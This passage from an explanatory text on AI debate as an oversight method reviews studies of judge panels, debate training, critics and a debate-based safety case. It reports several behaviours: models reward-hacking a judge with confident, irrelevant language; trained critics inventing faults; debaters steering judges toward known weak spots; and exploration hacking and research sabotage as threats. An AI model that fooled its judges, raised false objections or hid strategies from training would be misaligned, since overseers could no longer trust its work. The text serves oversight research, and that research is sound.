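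Carro and colleagues' results show both effects. When they combined individual human judges' answers into group votes, the majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent afterwards, the best result for human judges in the study.

Most of that rise came from the debate. Individual judges in these groups were right slightly less than half the time before the debate, so voting made the starting figure worse. After it, they were right 61.3 per cent of the time, so the weighted vote improved on them by only about 4 points. The percentages imply 72 groups, which means that the weighted vote was right in just two more groups than a plain majority vote. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, so discussion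 didn't help.

The theorem also assumes independent errors, and model judges, like model critics, often share theirs. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best model judge marked answers correctly 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best panel of three managed 89.61 per cent. If each of $K$ judges errs with probability $\epsilon$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the share who err is

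$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right].$$

Averaging three judges' scores reduces the variance by two-thirds if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 13 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, so adding more of them helped very little.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A vote among three judges was right 50.5 per cent of the time before the debates and 53.8 per cent after, which was not a significant gain. Weighting the votes gave 55.3 per cent, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. But half of these panels had a majority of judges with the false belief, so panels whose members never changed their minds would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, whatever their size.

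When such panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those with the true belief gave up a right answer more often than those with the false belief gave up a wrong one.

In seven-judge panels drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while in panels of identical judges accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The judges in the mixed-model panels also had different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels, which would have combined the two most promising remedies.

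Diversity among judges matters most when they make systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention and flaws in reasoning among the sources of such errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, even with a larger jury.

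Voudouris and colleagues also stress the worst case, the errors that a debater could steer the judge towards. When a debate narrows to one step, the debaters help to choose that step. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 5 per cent of possible steps, independently. A majority is then wrong about only 0.7 per cent of them. But if a dishonest debater can choose among 1,000 steps, the majority will be wrong about roughly seven, and the debater only has to steer the debate to one of those.

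Carro and colleagues' results don't show how a jury would cope with this, because their debaters argued for statements the experimenters had chosen. A model could learn to find such steps if its training rewarded it for winning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report a similar effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where models trained against a single model judge learn to fool it.

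## Training models to win debates

A model can learn to fool a judge because its reward in training depends on the judge's verdict. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model attempts the same question several times, the judge scores each attempt, and the training software makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the official found one version of the tutoring recommendation 75 per cent convincing and another 40 per cent, the model would shift slightly towards writing like the first.

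Most experiments so far have tested whether the judge reached the right verdict. When models are trained through debate, the main measure of success is whether the proposer's answers improve, since the trained model will usually answer without a critic or a judge.

### How a small error grows

A judge that is usually right can still ruin the training if it has one weakness that the model can discover.

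Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct before training, 39.9 per cent are ordinary mistakes, and 0.1 per cent are wrong answers in a style that happens to impress the judge. The judge accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers, 20 per cent of the ordinary mistakes and 95 per cent of the impressive ones. In a simple model of training, a kind of answer that starts with a share $s$ and has an acceptance rate $r$ ends up, after an amount of training $t$, with a share proportional to

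$$s\,e^{rt}.$$

| Training $t$ | Correct answers | Average reward | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.56 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.80 | 79% |
| 43 | 49% | 0.88 | 42% |
| 60 | 7% | 0.94 | 10% |

During training, the model's answers improve and then get much worse, while its reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the developers did not intend instead of doing the task better. The judge's weakness had little effect at the start because the model almost never exploited it.

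A critic would prevent the collapse if its objections made the judge accept the impressive wrong answers less often than the correct ones, even if the judge still made some mistakes.

### Accuracy and the incentive to tell the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols meant for training. As with open consultancy, a judge who always believes a model that is usually right will be accurate, but the model would get the same reward for lying.

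Their alternative measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_F$ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who always believes the model, the difference is 0.

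Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They report scores using a different formula, equal to twice the gap between $p_T$ and $p_F$. That gap was about 0.7 for debate, 0.62 when the judge answered alone, and between 0.14 and 0.18 for consultancy. Most of the incentive to tell the truth therefore came from what the judge already knew, and debate added less than 0.1. Consultancy did worse than the judge answering alone, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

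The models in this experiment argued for the answer they were assigned, but they were not trained to win debates. The results show how well the judge resists the lies that models tell today, but a model trained against that judge may learn to tell much more effective ones.

### Debaters that learned to quote more

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the first experiment in which training models to win debates made judges more accurate. A small Llama 3 model debated copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the software played out the debate from each. If the judge's final confidence in that side averaged $r_A$ after speech A and $r_B$ after speech B, the training treated A as the better speech with probability

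$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If one speech led to 70 per cent confidence and another to 60 per cent, the first would count as better with a probability of about 0.67, so the model learned less from narrow wins than from clear ones.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent. It also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. When the experimenters trained consultants in a similar way, the consultants persuaded the judge more often, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

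After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants quoted less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the judge they had trained against also did well with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true of consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge, while the debaters had learned to give more evidence.

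This is the best evidence from these experiments that training can improve the reasons a model gives. However, the debaters did not seem to gain anything from answering each other, since judges were just as accurate after one turn as after two. Because the experimenters assigned the answers, the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers.

### Training with a critic

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the proposer wrote its own answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic on problems like those in AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The proposer wrote a solution and the critic wrote a short criticism. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If it accepted the answer six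 of the eight times, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

The judge was not trained. On its own, it solved about two-thirds of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compared debate training with training that had no critic and with training that rewarded the proposer for matching the correct answers. The second comparison shows roughly the best result they could hope for.

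| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

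What happened after the peak matters more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge accepts 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, its score falls to 0.34, although it still judges 79 per cent of the answers correctly.

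Without a critic, this score fell steadily during training. The reward kept rising, but the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the simple model above. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and may well train past that point, so the critic's practical advantage is probably larger than two points.

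The proposer without a critic learned to persuade the judge with confident language and commentary unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on only a fifth of the problems, the reward hacking started sooner. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

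### A missing premise that the judge accepted

One wrong solution from the training without a critic depended on a missing premise. In the problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters, numbered 1 to 9, to type during the day. The boss puts each new letter on top of the pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type any remaining letters after lunch?

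The proposer assumed that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, and that the secretary would type letter 9 and then work down the rest, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, which makes 704 orders in total. The judge accepted 128 and repeated the proposer's reasoning almost step by step. That training gave neither of them a reason to check when letter 9 arrived.

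### What the critics learned

A critic trained to win debates can expose a gap between a model's reasons and its claim. In one debate, the proposer showed that a quantity could not be lower than about 3.62, then assumed that it could equal that bound. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one at that value. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

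In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic accused the proposer of mishandling a special case. The proposer had dealt with that case, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the trained critics mostly either pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge, or complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, which rarely did. Some critics were told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, critics often confirmed correct solutions, but by the end they almost never did, whatever their instructions. Training rewarded them only for getting the answer rejected.

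Length limits were essential. In early runs without them, the critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The reported runs limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, but note that a short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

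The judge also limited the critics' progress. In a separate experiment, the model learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when it was rewarded only for recognising them, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore earn nothing for finding a real flaw, so training only weakly favours real flaws over invented ones.

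### An extra round for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed the verdict when a judge checked finished answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise found that rebuttals brought no advantage in training with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own.

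With this judge, training without a critic went wrong sooner. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further. With both a critic and a reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic alone.

The debates themselves were poor. Critics mostly bluffed, for example by inventing faults in the solution, and proposers replied with more emphasis and accusation. Still, the judge looked at the mathematics more closely when there was a rebuttal, and the proposer's first solutions were better. A reader would have learned little from many of these exchanges about why a solution was right or wrong.

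### Better answers from worse verdicts

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare their results with a concurrent experiment that used a similar set-up with smaller models and easier mathematics problems. The proposer's answers improved in that experiment too, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers as training went on.

These results are compatible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge then wrongly rejects most correct answers, but the proposer still triples its expected reward by answering correctly.

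The experiment is weak evidence, because the published curves come from a single run of each protocol. The proposer could also solve most of the problems before training, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton think is why the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning. Still, Brown-Cohen and Kenton saw a similar result when they instructed both players to mislead their weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge accepted many of them, but the proposer ended up about as accurate as in ordinary debate training.

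A developer who wants only a more accurate proposer might accept this, but one who also wants the critic to check the proposer's work should not, because the training may have taught the critic to raise false objections.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this question in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a smaller Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then imitated training by drawing $n$ solutions at random and keeping the one that the judge rated highest. If a solution ranks $k$th from the bottom among $N$, this method picks it with probability

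$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen when $n$ is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when $n$ is 10. The researchers could select the critic's responses in a similar way, favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate.

Without a critic, more selection on programming problems made the judge more confident in the solutions but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic without selecting among its critiques reversed the decline in accuracy and also improved results on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference on any task. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but worsened results on formal proofs.

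Arcadia Alignment calls the finding about selected critiques inconclusive because it comes from only 28 problems. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged across them, and that picking the harshest critique adds little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train both players together. Both results could be right, because full training can discover a trick the model never used before and apply it to every problem, which picking from 50 solutions can't do. A critic that doesn't learn may cope with mild selection but fail against a proposer that keeps learning.

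One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length 1, its formula gave 6. A weak critique worked out this case, wrongly got 6 as well, and rejected the formula anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

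Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The program is wrong, but the critique miscalculates the right answer, which is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm and an average of four more to reach the other end. The judge reached the correct verdict by believing this miscalculation, and a critic trained on that verdict would have earned the full reward for it.

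### Rewarding the answer instead of the reasons

The DeepMind experiment has the same limitation. Under the judge's instructions, the proposer should win if its final answer was correct, so a correct answer with a bad argument deserved the full reward. The proposer still had some incentive to argue well, because the judge had to rely on its written solution, but nobody measured whether the arguments improved along with the answers.

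Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that rewarding the final answer also makes the judge's work harder. If the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the final answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem themselves to find out. A judge who ruled on whether the solution established its answer could stop at the flaw. The original argument for debate depends on the judge having to check only one step, and rewarding the final answer gives up part of that advantage.

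The instructions did include one rule about support, which was to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. The judge had to decide which results were advanced. A judge who ruled on support throughout would have to make a similar decision at every step, because almost every solution skips something. Without an agreed standard, critics could learn to object to any omission, and proposers could learn to write long solutions that left nothing out and were very hard to check.

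For the tutoring recommendation, a developer might reward the model based on whether scores rose after districts followed its advice. That would favour recommendations that turn out well. But a model that recommended good programmes using data from 12 schools and no comparison would get the same reward as one that had checked the other schools, so the reward would not train it to check.

### From training results to a safety case

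Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model to do AI research inside a closed data centre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four main claims:

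1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small proportion of cases.
3. The proportion stays small while the company uses the model, because debate training continues.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The DeepMind experiment provides some evidence about the first claim. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training debate each other. Later versions beat earlier ones at first, but after about 40 per cent of training neither side was clearly improving, and the players did not cycle between strategies. This suggests training had settled, though not necessarily on the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry especially about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful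 strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They know of no reliable way to rule it out.

Reward hacking matters for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out over many debates, but not its systematic ones. The training without a critic shows how much damage systematic errors can do. A critic reduced that damage in this experiment, but the best proposer was still wrong on a quarter of the problems. Much of this was probably lack of skill, since training on the correct answers still left 23 per cent wrong. The sketch is also meant for prover-estimator debate, whereas the DeepMind critics made a single objection.

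Continued training supports the third claim only if it does no harm. Accuracy stayed stable when the model trained with a critic, which is encouraging because training without one made the model worse. But those runs used one kind of mathematics problem throughout, while a research model would keep being given new kinds of work.

None of these experiments tests the fourth claim, which depends on the setting. If the model takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1 per cent of them are bad, it will take about 10 bad actions on average. The company then has to show that sabotage would need many more than that, even if the model chose its errors to do the most harm. At an error rate of 25 per cent, the model would take about 250 bad actions on average.

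Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and concede that a research paper could contain only true statements and still mislead. Before the company uses a paper, their procedure calls for several debates on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The debates could also address whether the results support the conclusions, but someone would first have to show that a judge can reliably reward good support.
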